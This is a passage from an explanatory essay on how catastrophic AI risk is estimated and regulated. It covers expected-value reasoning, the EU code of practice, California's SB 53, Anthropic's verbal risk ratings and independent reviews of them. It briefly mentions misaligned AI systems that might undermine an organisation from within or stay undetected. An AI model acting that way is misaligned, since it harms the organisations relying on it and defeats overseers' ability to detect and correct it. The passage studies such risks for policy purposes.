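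Maximising expected value has the opposite weakness, because a large enough loss can dominate the decision however improbable it is. Suppose extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. A one in a billion chance of extinction then counts as much as ten million deaths, and lowering that chance by a tenth counts for more than saving 900,000 people for certain. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. Ignoring every probability below some floor, such as one in a million, would avoid this problem but create others. A thousand separate dangers just under the floor add up to almost 0.1%, and an analyst could exclude nearly any danger by splitting it into small enough parts.

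### What regulators ask for and companies report

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may give a range of percentages and a range of damages in euros, but a single word such as "moderate" or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high" is also enough.

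Companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They normally define risk tiers by what a model can do, and can add probability estimates. They can go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been. No such history exists for catastrophes, so companies have to guess how large the margin should be.

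The code does require one kind of forecast that people can check. For each risk with tiers, companies have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and joint forecasts. This is close to the milestone forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor approve of. It is less clear whether officials can make good use of it. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of monitoring the frontier of AI development, and urged the office to set up a foresight unit.

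California's law SB 53 is more exact about severity than about probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, it covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. "Plausibly" could mean a chance of 1% or of one in a million.

Anthropic's risk ratings for 2026 are in words. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a later model's safety documentation, which had called the alignment risk "low" although another section rated it "very low". In August, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where an AI system might undermine an organisation from within, rose to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026),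 the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. With only verbal ratings, a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by a fifth or by a factor of ten.

The argument behind the August rating has the structure of a risk model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes undetected, severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and its harm as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on LessWrong, explains that the company divides the expected harm by type of misalignment and treats each part as a product of three terms. For the misalignment that Anthropic has already observed, the guide lists the terms as "high", "low" and "low", which can't be multiplied without numbers. In the invented example above, risks of 0.1%, 1% and 8% lead to three different choices, but a reasonable person could call any of these risks "low".

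Numbers wouldn't fix a weak argument. In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a "very low" catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The review was a useful check on a rating expressed in words. Such checks vary in independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

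A regulator setting a numerical threshold would have to specify which number it applies to. A limit of 3% on the predictive probability would allow both Forecaster A's system and Forecaster B's. A rule that developers must be 95% confident that the monthly risk is below 5% would allow only A's, because B thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 20%. The second rule penalises ignorance, which gives developers a reason to investigate the risk but also a reason to claim more certainty than they have.

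Any such threshold needs a risk model that people can trust, and the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues explains why these models are hard to validate. Analysts normally compare a model's predictions with what happened, but these models are meant to help prevent the events that would allow the comparison. The workshop participants proposed partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see whether the result depends on an uncertain figure. They can test single steps, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing that with the figure used in the model. They can also keep a list of assumptions and revise the model when one fails, without waiting for an annual review.

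Jackson and colleagues conclude that the standard of proof should depend on how a model is used. A model that gives only a lower bound on the risk is a poor basis for setting a threshold, but it may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. Two models could give very different estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks and still rank three safeguards in the same order, and a government with money for only one safeguard could use that ranking to choose. The matching rankings would be stronger evidence if the two models didn't share their assumptions.
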